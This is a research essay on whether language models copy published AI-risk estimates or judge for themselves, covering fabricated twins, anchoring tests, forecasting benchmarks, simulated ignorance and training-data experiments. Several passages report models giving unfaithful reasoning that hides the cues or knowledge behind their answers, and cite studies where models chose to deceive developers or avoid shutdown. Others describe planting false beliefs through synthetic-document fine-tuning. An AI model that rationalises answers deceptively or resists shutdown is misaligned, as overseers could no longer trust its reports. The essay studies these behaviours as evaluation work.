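*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used twins to test whether a model can play a survey respondent who knows less than it does. The real items were obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. For example, the twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". The researchers generated 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise them.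 From the rest, they chose one twin for each of 178 real items, 88 with a favourable record and 90 with an unfavourable one.

Five commercial models, two from Google's Gemini family and three from OpenAI's GPT family, then gave 145,560 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt described a respondent and stated that this person had never heard of the item. A model that followed the instruction perfectly should have rated real items and their twins alike, but real items with favourable records scored 0.32 points higher on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for all five models and for 72 of the 88 items.

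The models' descriptions of what the respondent knew showed no sign of this. In a separate check of two of the models, with 96 questions per model, the simulated respondent never claimed to know a real item. If the same holds for AI risk, a model's statement that it has set the surveys aside is poor evidence that it has.

Items with unfavourable records scored almost the same as their twins on average (+0.08), but this average combined opposite differences. Where the question was about safety, as it was for household chemicals and food additives, the real items scored 0.36 points lower than their twins. They scored 0.44 points higher for brands and civic organisations, where questions such as how likely the respondent was to buy from a company related only indirectly to the bad record.

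Lee and colleagues suggest that two effects may be at work. A real name may earn a higher rating just for being familiar, whatever the facts, while the content of the facts pushes ratings up or down. If both effects are equally strong for good and bad items, simple arithmetic separates them:

familiarity = (favourable gap + unfavourable gap) / 2

content = (favourable gap − unfavourable gap) / 2

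For household chemicals, the gaps were +0.285 and −0.565, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and +0.425 for content. For brands, the gaps were +0.505 and +0.631, which gives +0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for content. This explanation is tentative because the team grouped the subjects this way after seeing the results, and the subjects differ in more than their questions. It is more certain that averaging over different kinds of question can hide effects that cancel out.

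Invented names are also imperfect controls. When the models were not asked to play a respondent, they rated twins of favourable items 0.79 points above twins of unfavourable ones, so the invented names seem to have kept some of the originals' connotations. Some of the 0.32-point gap could therefore come from how the names look rather than from stored knowledge. The study also had no human comparison group to show how people who had never heard of the items would rate them.

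Nobody appears to have adapted this method to AI risk. The twin would have to share AI's dangerous properties rather than resemble its name in spelling. A researcher could invent "velline colonies", networks of cultured cells that can plan, outperform people at intellectual work and multiply cheaply. Companies breed them by selection, can't inspect their goals and are racing to sell them. The model would read this description in one session and a description of AI listing the same properties in another. In each session, it would estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

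A coherent judge should give similar probabilities for AI and velline colonies, since the stated grounds for concern are the same. A model that answers 10% for AI and 40% for velline colonies may be keeping its AI answer close to a published figure. It may instead be relying on assumptions about AI that the description leaves out, such as that governments are already drafting rules for it. A model might also give lower probabilities to unfamiliar dangers because they sound made up.

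The greatest difficulty is that a fair twin resembles AI so closely that a model may recognise it. The auditor can ask the model in a separate session which real technology the description resembles, much as Lee and colleagues asked whether models recognised their invented names, and discard any twin that prompts the answer "AI". But the remaining twins will tend to leave out something important about AI. It would help to write several twins, some closer to AI than others, and check whether the answers move towards 10% as the resemblance grows.

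### Changing one stated fact

A judgement depends on reasons, so changing a reason should change the answer. To test this, a researcher writes two briefings about the future of AI that are identical except for one relevant fact, and gives each to the model in separate sessions. A third version changes only something irrelevant, such as the city where the leading company has its offices. A model that recites a figure should give about the same number each time, while a model that judges should move its estimate in the right direction for the relevant fact and leave it unchanged for the irrelevant one. Nobody knows how far a given fact ought to move the estimate, so the test can check only the direction of the change.

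The Forecasting Research Institute has run a similar test on AI risk. Its four models first forecast the highest score any AI system would reach within six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks. Each model then had to assume the score would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, above its median. Under that assumption, the four models' combined probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

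The estimates moved in the direction that most arguments about AI risk imply, which would not have happened if the model had only repeated a stored number. However, the test was easy, because the idea that more capable AI is more dangerous is so common in writing about the subject that a model could raise its number by association, without working anything out. A model imitating experts would also have raised its number, because the LEAP experts gave higher probabilities under rapid progress.

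A harder version would use two briefings, where the one that sounds worse implies less risk. In both, AI systems try to deceive their developers 400 times in a year. Auditors catch 398 of the attempts in the first briefing and two in the second. The first contains far more reports of AI systems caught lying, so a model that reacts to alarming words might raise its risk estimate, but one that follows the reasoning should lower it because the developers can evidently detect deception.

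Even a correct movement could be a small adjustment to a recited figure. A model might start from 10%, go down to 8% on reading good news, and pass the test with most of its answer still copied. Combining the changed fact with a fabricated twin would show how much of the answer is copied, at least roughly. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| | Developers can detect deception | Developers can't detect deception |
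|---|---|---|
| Velline colonies | 10% | 50% |
| AI | 10% | 25% |

When developers can detect deception, both technologies get a 10% chance of catastrophe, so comparing them only in that case would have shown no sign of recall. When developers lose that ability, the estimate rises to 50% for velline colonies but only to 25% for AI. The AI estimate moved half as far on the log-odds scale, because its odds tripled from 1/9 to 1/3 while the odds for velline colonies rose ninefold, from 1/9 to 1.

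The copying-weight formula turns this into an estimate of w, the share of the AI answer that comes from a published figure. The published figure is the same in both AI sessions, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one answer from the other:

change for AI = (1 − w) · change in own judgement

If no published figure affects the answers about velline colonies, the change in those answers equals the change in the model's own judgement. The AI answer moved half as far, so 1 − w is 0.5 and the copying weight w is also 0.5. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one also removes any constant effect of familiarity, such as a tendency to give invented dangers lower odds.

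This estimate can be too low or too high. If the model links the velline colonies to AI and the published figure influences both sets of answers, the twin's answers will move too little and the estimated copying weight will be too small. If the model has learned facts about real AI that make the briefing less believable, it may rightly give the changed fact less weight for AI, and the estimate will be too large. Setting both stories in a fictional world would reduce the second error, but a model might then treat the AI story as fiction and stop using the published figures, whose influence the test is meant to detect. Rounding also adds noise. An auditor would need many twins and many different facts to conclude much more from an estimate of 0.5 than that the copying weight is neither 0 nor 1.

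## Giving the model a figure, or telling it to ignore one

An auditor who can't change the figures a model has stored can still change the ones in its prompt. The auditor can supply a figure, true or altered, and measure how closely the answer follows it. The auditor can also tell the model to ignore published estimates, as a civil servant who wants a fresh opinion would naturally do. Both methods are inexpensive and work on any commercial model.

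### The anchoring index

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even when it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and language models do it too. To measure it, an auditor mentions a high figure in some sessions and a low one in others. The *anchoring index* is the share of the distance between the two figures that shows up in the model's answers. On the log-odds scale:

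index = [logit(answer after high figure) − logit(answer after low figure)] / [logit(high figure) − logit(low figure)]

Suppose some prompts mention a survey that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, others mention one that put it at 2%, and the model answers 12% and 6% respectively. The odds for 20% are 12.25 times the odds for 2%, and the odds for 12% are 2.14 times the odds for 6%. The index is ln 2.14 / ln 12.25, or 0.30. It would be 0 if the figures had made no difference and 1 if the answers had moved as far apart as the figures. Many psychologists calculate the index with ordinary numbers instead of log-odds, which here gives (12 − 6)/(20 − 2), or 0.33.

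The index needs more than one pair of answers. If a model's answers vary around 10% by about 4 points, as Kauk's data suggest, an index from a single pair has a standard error of about 0.25, so a result of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. With 20 sessions for each figure, the standard error falls to about 0.06.

If the model averages the supplied figure with the answer it would otherwise have given, the index is the copying weight for the supplied figure. The same arithmetic gives the answer the model would have produced with no figure in the prompt, about 9.5% in this example. It doesn't show where the 9.5% came from, because a model that had stored "roughly 10%" from its training text and one that had reasoned through the question could give the same answers in every session.

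So a low index is easy to misread. A model that recites the 2023 survey regardless of the prompt would have an index of zero. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found something similar on questions with known answers, where confident models resisted misleading numbers equally well whether their answers were right or wrong.

### Copying market prices

The best-documented case of a model following a supplied figure comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well models predict real events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on the main leaderboard the prompt includes the market's forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best model on these questions largely because it repeated the market's number. Its forecasts correlated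 at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Of 122 forecasts, 26 matched the market price exactly, and half were within about half a percentage point of it.

A high correlation alone wouldn't prove copying, because two good forecasters will often agree. Dominus (2026) also points out in *The Copier Line* that about half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close to the price. Comparing the same models with and without the price is a better test. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, and Dominus worked out the scores as of August 2026. On a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50, the typical baseline score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of these models' measured skill on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt. Submitting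 that price unchanged would have scored higher still, at 70.93.

The benchmark's best entries have since improved a great deal. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting or copying market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about copying is fair.

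Dominus's analysis partly answers it. Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price in the prompt. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 5.67 and 4.67 points above the 70.93 that copying earned. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

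Copying can't explain everything AI forecasters have achieved. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's other questions, which come from data series such as inflation and share prices and have no market forecast to copy. In a separate contest, reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference that could easily be chance. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions and asks how quickly that success fades on other kinds. A capable forecaster may still repeat a number when one is available. GPT-4.5 had the number in its prompt, but a number learned in training might have the same effect.

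### When following a figure is sensible

GPT-4.5's behaviour was defensible, since market prices are accurate and a forecaster who ignored them would usually do worse. The right weight for a price depends on how accurate the price and the forecaster are, and it can be worked out from past results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system and calculates which mixture of its forecasts and market prices would have been most accurate. On ForecastBench's market questions, the best mixture gave the system's forecasts about 87% of the weight, with an uncertainty range of 42% to 100%. On a harder set of questions, where the market was more accurate than the system, the system's forecasts got only about a third of the weight, but the mixture was still more accurate than either alone.

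No such calculation is possible for extinction, so if a model's answers have an index of 0.30 for a survey of AI researchers, nobody can say whether that is too much deference or too little. A reasonable person with no settled view might well shift their answer that far after learning what a few thousand researchers thought.

For an irrelevant number, however, the right index is zero. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested both cases. For each of 50 factual questions, Jhang multiplied the true answer by 1.5 to get the high figure and divided it by 1.5 to get the low one. Some prompts attributed the figure to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same figure to a reliable reference source. Subtracting the random-number index from the reliable-source index shows how much the model responds to the source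 and not just to the number.

The models differed widely in how far they followed random numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had an index of about 0.95, meaning its answers moved almost all the way to the random numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved. That may be weak evidence about their judgement, at least for GPT-6.1 Sol, which already knew many of the answers in a preliminary test and so had little reason to follow a random number. Questions about AI risk have no known answer for a model to rely on, though a memorised survey median might have the same effect.

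Nobody seems to have run Jhang's comparison on AI risk, but it would be easy to adapt. An auditor would put 2% or 20% in the prompt and describe it either as the median of a survey of AI researchers or as the number on a raffle ticket.

| Index for a survey figure | Index for a raffle ticket | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Well above zero | Near zero | The model treats the survey as evidence |
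| Well above zero | About the same | Any number in the prompt pulls the answer |
| Near zero | Near zero | The model has a firm answer, either its own or a recited one |

The survey in the prompt should be invented or published after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model that has stored the 2023 median of 5% may recognise that a claimed median of 20% is false, and not moving its estimate towards 20% would then be a sign of good recall. The auditor could also vary the quality of the survey. A model that shifts its estimate as much for a poll of a dozen conference visitors as for one of several thousand researchers is not weighing evidence, even if it ignores numbers from raffle tickets.

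Even the most sensible pattern, in the first row of the table, would not give the civil servant a second opinion. In practice, a question that begins "Elon Musk says 20%, what do you think?" also gives the model an anchor, as does pasting in a draft briefing that quotes the surveys.

### Irrelevant numbers and longer reasoning

Other experiments confirm that anchoring is common in language models, though they disagree about how to reduce it. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models. In one format, they asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then asked for the quantity itself. The average index on the ordinary scale ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a very small Llama model. Studies of people usually find 0.4 to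 0.6. In the other, they put an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both formats, each model showed clear anchoring on between 22% and 61% of questions.

A sentence about a slot machine might distract a model even without its number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) controlled for this in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* by comparing each prompt containing a number with a copy that replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. The four small models they tested chose among nine answers. Compared with the Xs, low numbers lowered the average answer by 4% to 14% of the range of options, and high numbers raised it by 2% to 20%. An auditor could use the same control when testing AI-risk questions.

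Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in the two reasoning models and suggested that reasoning helps. But those models also differed from the rest in size and training, which could explain their resistance instead. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested the idea more directly by changing how much the same model was allowed to reason. It gave seven models 30 management scenarios, five of them about anchoring, in versions with and without a misleading feature. The models chose their answers from a numbered scale. In all seven, the anchor pulled answers towards it, by an average of 16% of the scale, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

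This is a better comparison than one between different models, but the amount of reasoning varied less than the settings suggest. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever reasoning was on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even with the limit at zero. With only five anchoring scenarios, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from reasoning.

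The two results may be compatible. Huang and colleagues asked mostly about facts, where a model that reasons can sometimes retrieve or calculate the right number. Kraishan used judgement calls, where there is less to retrieve or calculate. Estimating AI risk is more like a judgement call, and in Kauk's study the amount of reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

Kraishan also tried a one-line instruction telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result just missed statistical significance. Even if the effect is real, making a model notice a number removes little of that number's influence on the answer.

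### Pretending not to know

The strongest evidence on telling models to ignore what they know comes from tests that ask them to forecast past events. In some of these tests, researchers tell the model to use only information from before a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions were settled before the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models, so the outcomes could have been in every model's training data. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, too late for any model to have learned the outcomes. They told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had been settled. If the models could follow that instruction, they should have done about equally well on both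 groups.

The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. Li and colleagues scored forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25. Telling the models to disregard the outcomes closed 48% of the gap between the two groups, but their answers still drew on those outcomes.

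The later questions do not seem to have been much harder, since human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two groups. GPT-5.1's training text ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so questions settled in the last three months of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. It was not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions that neither could have read about. Each model's accuracy also dropped sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

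DeepSeek might have done well without having stored the outcomes, because its training text also contained more of the news leading up to them. Li and colleagues argue against this, but their comparison doesn't really rule it out. The prompt had excluded everything after 2022, so a model that used either the outcomes or the news from the autumn of 2024 was not following the instruction.

Asking models to write out their reasoning with the date instruction in place changed the scores only slightly. The gap remained even though an automated check found no references to anything after the permitted date in about 98% of the written reasoning. The check agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time on a small sample.

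The leak was rarely visible. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited parliamentary votes it was supposed to ignore. Looking only for such cases would have missed nearly all of the effect.

The three reasoning models in the study wrote the most compliant-looking reasoning but complied least, with the largest gaps. When models wrote out their reasoning under the date instruction, the gap was 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the other six. Li and colleagues suspect that when training rewards both correct answers and compliant-looking reasoning, models learn to justify an answer they already have. Three models are too few to establish that, and the larger gap could also be because the reasoning models remembered more.

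The instruction worked best on obscure subjects. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, probably because news of elections and wars appears in training text far more often than company results do. The well-known p(doom) estimates are presumably closer to election results in how often they appear.

These results explain why *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on past events. They don't give a number for AI risk, because a leaked survey median doesn't necessarily make an extinction estimate more accurate. Telling a model to ignore surveys won't necessarily remove 48% of their influence.

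### Asking for an estimate "without parroting"

Telling a model to ignore a figure could even move its answer further from the one it would give if it really didn't know the figure. Christian and Mazor (2026) could check for this effect in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* because the information they wanted models to ignore was in the prompt and could be removed. They asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including race and gender changed GPT-4.1's log-odds of answering "yes" by 3.85 on average, compared with leaving them out. Telling it to ignore those details raised the difference to 4.64, and telling it to answer as if it had never known them raised it to 9.24. The instructions reduced some of the favouritism between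 groups, but they also changed how readily the model answered "yes" regardless of group.

Jhang found a milder version of the same problem. Models read a short everyday story and its ending, then had to ignore the ending and estimate how likely it had been. Four of the six model set-ups gave the true ending a slightly lower probability than they had when they didn't know it. This looks like overcorrection, though the cause is uncertain.

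A model told not to parrot published estimates might also overcorrect, which would be a negative weight in the copying-weight formula. If the model's own estimate was 10%, the published median was 5%, and the weight was −0.5, it would answer about 14%. That answer would look independent because it matched no survey, but it would still depend on the published median. If the median had been 20%, the same model would have answered about 7%.

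Christian and Mazor did find a method that worked: they let the model ask a fresh copy of itself the question, without the details about race and gender. This wouldn't work for AI risk, because a new session removes only what was in the prompt, and every copy of the model has learned from training text that includes the surveys. An auditor can get closer to testing the model without that knowledge by asking about a fabricated twin.

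The public poll hosted by Opper that ruled out expert estimates had a median of 21%, higher than the typical answer in Kauk's study. The difference could be due to less copying, overcorrection or the poll's broader question, and the poll provides no way to tell these explanations apart.

The calculations in the replies left plenty of room for a model to reach whatever number seemed right. Multiplying 80%, 50% and 25% gives 10%, while changing the last factor to 50% gives 20%, and few readers could say which version was more reasonable. In one reply, DeepSeek R1 calculated 37.5% for its final factor, then used 50% "for simplicity". Using 37.5% would have given 10%, but it reported 14%. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6%, gave a range of 5% to 15%, and then reported a central value of 7%, although the user had told it not to adjust the result after calculating it. These replies illustrate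 that a derivation may only loosely constrain its result, but they do not show how often models depart from their own arithmetic.

The prompt is still useful even if the model didn't work out the total itself, because the civil servant can dispute each assumption in the reply, which they can't do with a bare "10%". If they think a 45% chance of failed alignment is too high, they can put in their own number and recalculate the total.

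### A rationale that cites no survey

A model's number may come from a survey even if its explanation contains arguments about deception, competition and oversight but no reference to a survey. In the forecasting study, nearly all of the reasoning was free of forbidden information, but the scores showed that the information still had an effect.

Kraishan summarises two earlier studies that found the same thing by planting hints. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' step-by-step explanations can justify an answer without mentioning the cue that produced it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers less than half the time. In a more recent example, Betley and colleagues' giraffe question, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its assumptions until the total suited the good cause.

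These studies don't show that written reasoning never affects a model's answer. It plainly helps models solve mathematics problems, and its errors can be checked. An explanation of a p(doom) estimate can't be checked in that way, because the same arguments are compatible with 2%, 10% or 40%, so something other than those arguments may have determined the number.

A missing citation is only weak evidence that the model didn't copy a published figure. As a rough example, suppose the civil servant thinks it equally likely that the model copied and that it didn't. Suppose also that a model that copied would mention a survey 25% of the time, and one that didn't would mention one as background 10% of the time. Seeing no mention then lowers the probability of copying from 50% to 45%. If the prompt tells the model not to cite experts, almost no reply will mention them whether or not the model copied,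 so the probability stays at about 50%. Asking for an answer without parroting therefore removes most of the little evidence the explanation might have provided.

A model's admission that it relied on outside figures is better evidence of how it reached its answer than its failure to mention any. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its explanation for one meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. That statement fits its results, and a system that had ignored the markets would have had little reason to make it.

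If the civil servant has only the model's explanation, they can still check how closely it determines the probability. They can delete the number, along with any phrase that hints at it, and ask a few colleagues what probability the remaining argument supports. If the colleagues' answers range from 1% to 50%, the argument can't have fixed the model's answer at 10%.

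## Removing or altering the figures in training

Changing a model's training text changes what it learns about published estimates, whereas a prompt leaves what it has learned in place. If two models differ only in whether their training text contained the published figures, a consistent difference between their risk estimates must come from those figures. This is the most direct test of recitation, but most other tests are far cheaper.

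Training also has more lasting effects than prompting. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Some versions of the model learned a claim from training documents, while others read it in a persuasive prompt. Both kinds used the claim in related tasks. The team then told the models to answer according to what they actually believed, and had a second model argue against the claim. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the trained ones mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic science or history.

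### Training with and without the figures

The first design needs three versions of the same training text: the complete text, one with all the arguments about AI risk but none of the published figures, and one with neither. Other text replaces whatever is removed, so all three are the same length. The researcher trains a model from scratch on each version, gives all three models the same assistant training, and asks them the survey question in many sessions. The difference between the first two models' answers is the effect of the figures, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the arguments.

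A fourth version could change the figures instead of deleting them, for instance by turning every survey median of 5% into 20%. A model trained without the figures still has to give an answer, and may default to a round number like 10%. A model trained on the altered figures should give a higher answer if it is reciting, and a preference for round numbers can't easily explain that increase.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the closest existing experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material about AI. They used a list of blocked terms to flag 9.3% of the main training text and replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from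 articles, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which the team had written no matching stories. Some of the effect remained after assistant training. The reported error bars cover differences between prompt wordings but not between training runs, so chance in training could account for part of the smaller differences.

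This is good evidence that training text about AI affects a model's predictions of how an AI will behave. The team didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so the study doesn't show how the same text affects that estimate. But Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could easily test the filtered and unfiltered versions with Kauk's question. If both gave about 10%, the published figures would look much less important. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the filter removed arguments along with figures.

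Training each of these models took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so the three-version design would need about 60,000. A variant that needs less computing might change only the end of training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added stories by including them only in the last 10% of training.

### What deletion leaves behind

Finding every figure is difficult because a filter that looks for "5%" and "extinction" will miss "one in twenty" and "worse odds than Russian roulette". It might also keep "about half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more", which implies a median of about 10%. Even without such a sentence, a model may be able to infer the figure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier work in which language models inferred an unstated value from indirect evidence scattered across their training text.

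Deleting every document that quotes the survey removes too much. Such a document probably also explains why some researchers are worried, so a model trained without it loses those reasons along with the numbers. Editing out only the numbers keeps the reasons, but the model can still learn from a sentence with a blank that a survey found something worth reporting.

A model would still be able to imitate experts even if every published survey figure were deleted from its training data. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of particular companies in a quarterly US survey. The individual answers have never been public, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Given a company profile, web search and the person's earlier answers, it predicted new answers reasonably well. Its predictions were still significantly related to the new answers after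 the researchers controlled for the person's previous answer, so the model wasn't just repeating that answer.

In the finance survey, the model's answers for people with no earlier answers in the prompt varied only 26% as much as the humans' answers. In Kauk's study, the models' answers varied 20% as much as the researchers'. A model's answers can therefore vary very little when it has no individual answers to copy, although past averages from the finance survey were public and may have reduced the variation there.

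### Models whose training text stops at a date

The second design uses *chronologically consistent* models, which train only on text available by a given date. Economists build them so that forecasts of past events can't draw on later knowledge. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. To test for recitation, a researcher would ask versions from before and after a survey the same question and check whether the later versions' answers are closer to the survey's result. Versions in the same family are built the same way, unlike commercial models with different cutoffs, which also differ in size and training method.

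In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They trained each one on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, selected by the date a crawler saved them. As expected, the models were worse at predicting text from after their cutoffs.

Assistant training could have reintroduced later information, because modern people and models write the usual training examples. The team therefore had a model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words. A program discarded any pair that used other words. An AI-risk experiment would need similar care, because a model could learn the 10% figure from examples written by a chatbot that already answers 10%, even if every survey had been deleted from the training data.

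To measure leakage, Yan and colleagues had each model rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. They split the newest model's rating into the rating from a model whose training text ended before the headline appeared and the difference between the two ratings. The difference also predicted share returns. When it was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was 0.26 percentage points higher. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, had found only modest leakage in a similar task, so results from finance don't show how much leakage to expect for AI risk.

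The same subtraction would show how much a model's risk estimate changed after a survey came out, but a year of new training text also covers new AI systems, arguments and accidents. A survey with a surprising result would help, as would a comparison over a longer period. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, so models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2015 can't have stored any of its medians. Their training text would also lack nearly everything that happened in AI afterwards.

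Some models are trained only on text written long before anyone discussed AI risk. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Models of this kind assign lower probability to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities stay fairly flat over time, which suggests that the older models' training data does exclude later text. A researcher could describe advanced AI to Talkie and ask for the chance of catastrophe. If it answered 10%, the number would probably come more from a general habit than from any survey.

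These models are weak by current standards. The *DatedGPT* models scored about 23% to 24% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. Yan and colleagues point out that small models can still reveal leakage. Small models can probably reveal copied survey figures too, but they can't show what a capable model would conclude without those figures, because a model that fails school-level questions may be unable to judge AI risk at all. A larger model might copy less, or it might remember the figures better and copy more.

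### Teaching a model a false median

The third design starts with an existing model and is much cheaper. *Synthetic-document fine-tuning* further trains a model on invented articles, papers and web pages that all treat a false claim as true. In Slocum and colleagues' version, a language model first writes a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, then writes and revises many kinds of documents from that world. The team mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Writing a full set cost about $80.

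Suppose a model answers 10% when asked for its own estimate of AI risk. A researcher invents a 2026 survey of AI researchers because, as in the prompt test, the model has probably stored the real 2023 median. The researcher trains one copy of the model on documents that report the invented survey's median as 30%, and a second copy, the control, on the same documents with 30% changed to 5%. In new sessions, the researcher asks each copy for the survey's median, to check that it learned the figure, and separately for its own estimate. The results below are made up.

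| Extra training documents | Median recalled for the invented survey | Own estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | "unknown" | 10% |
| Survey with a 5% median (control) | 5% | 9% |
| Survey with a 30% median | 30% | 16% |

The effect is the anchoring index again, with the figures in training instead of the prompt:

effect = [logit(16%) − logit(9%)] / [logit(30%) − logit(5%)]

The odds for 16% are 1.93 times the odds for 9%, and the odds for 30% are 8.14 times the odds for 5%, so the effect is ln 1.93 / ln 8.14, or 0.31. In log-odds, the model's own estimate moved about a third as far as the survey median did. The calculation leaves out the original model because the control group's fall from 10% to 9% could come from either the 5% median or the extra training.

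With 20 sessions per model and the variation seen in Kauk's data, the standard error would be about 0.07. That estimate covers only variation between sessions, so the researcher should also train several copies in each group, with freshly written documents. If the treated model recalled the median as 25% on average, the formula should use 25% instead of 30%, which raises the effect to 0.36.

A third group would help rule out the possibility that reading "30%" thousands of times makes a model more likely to say 30%, or anything near it, about any subject. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes brought up the false claim when answering distantly related questions, although mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a special marker before each synthetic document greatly reduced this. The third group's documents would report a 5% median for AI risk and say that 30% of respondents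 expected to change employer. If this group estimated the risk at 12%, about half of the apparent effect would come from the number alone.

Testing many medians would normally require a new training run for each. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. Before this training, the model treated new false claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time on simple questions. After training on 10,000 other claims, it did so 86% of the time. With such a model, a researcher could test medians of 2%, 5%, 30% and 60% in one afternoon. But the trained model gave up claims more easily when challenged than models fine-tuned on a single claim did. It was also worse at treating events after its knowledge cutoff as its own knowledge, which could matter for a 2026 survey because it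 may fall after the cutoff.

### A fact about a survey

If the false median has no effect on the model's own estimate, the model may not rely on surveys, or fine-tuning may have taught it an isolated fact.

The forum post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports cases of the second kind. Its author used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how true the model took statements to be. After training on false baking instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score for the main claim rose by 0.38, while its average score for related claims fell by 0.02. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the main claim's score rose by 0.53 and the average for related claims rose by 0.27. Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects in their 70-billion-parameter model, especially when the training documents were varied. When the documents were all of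 one kind, the model learned the claim well enough to answer direct questions but did less well on indirect ones.

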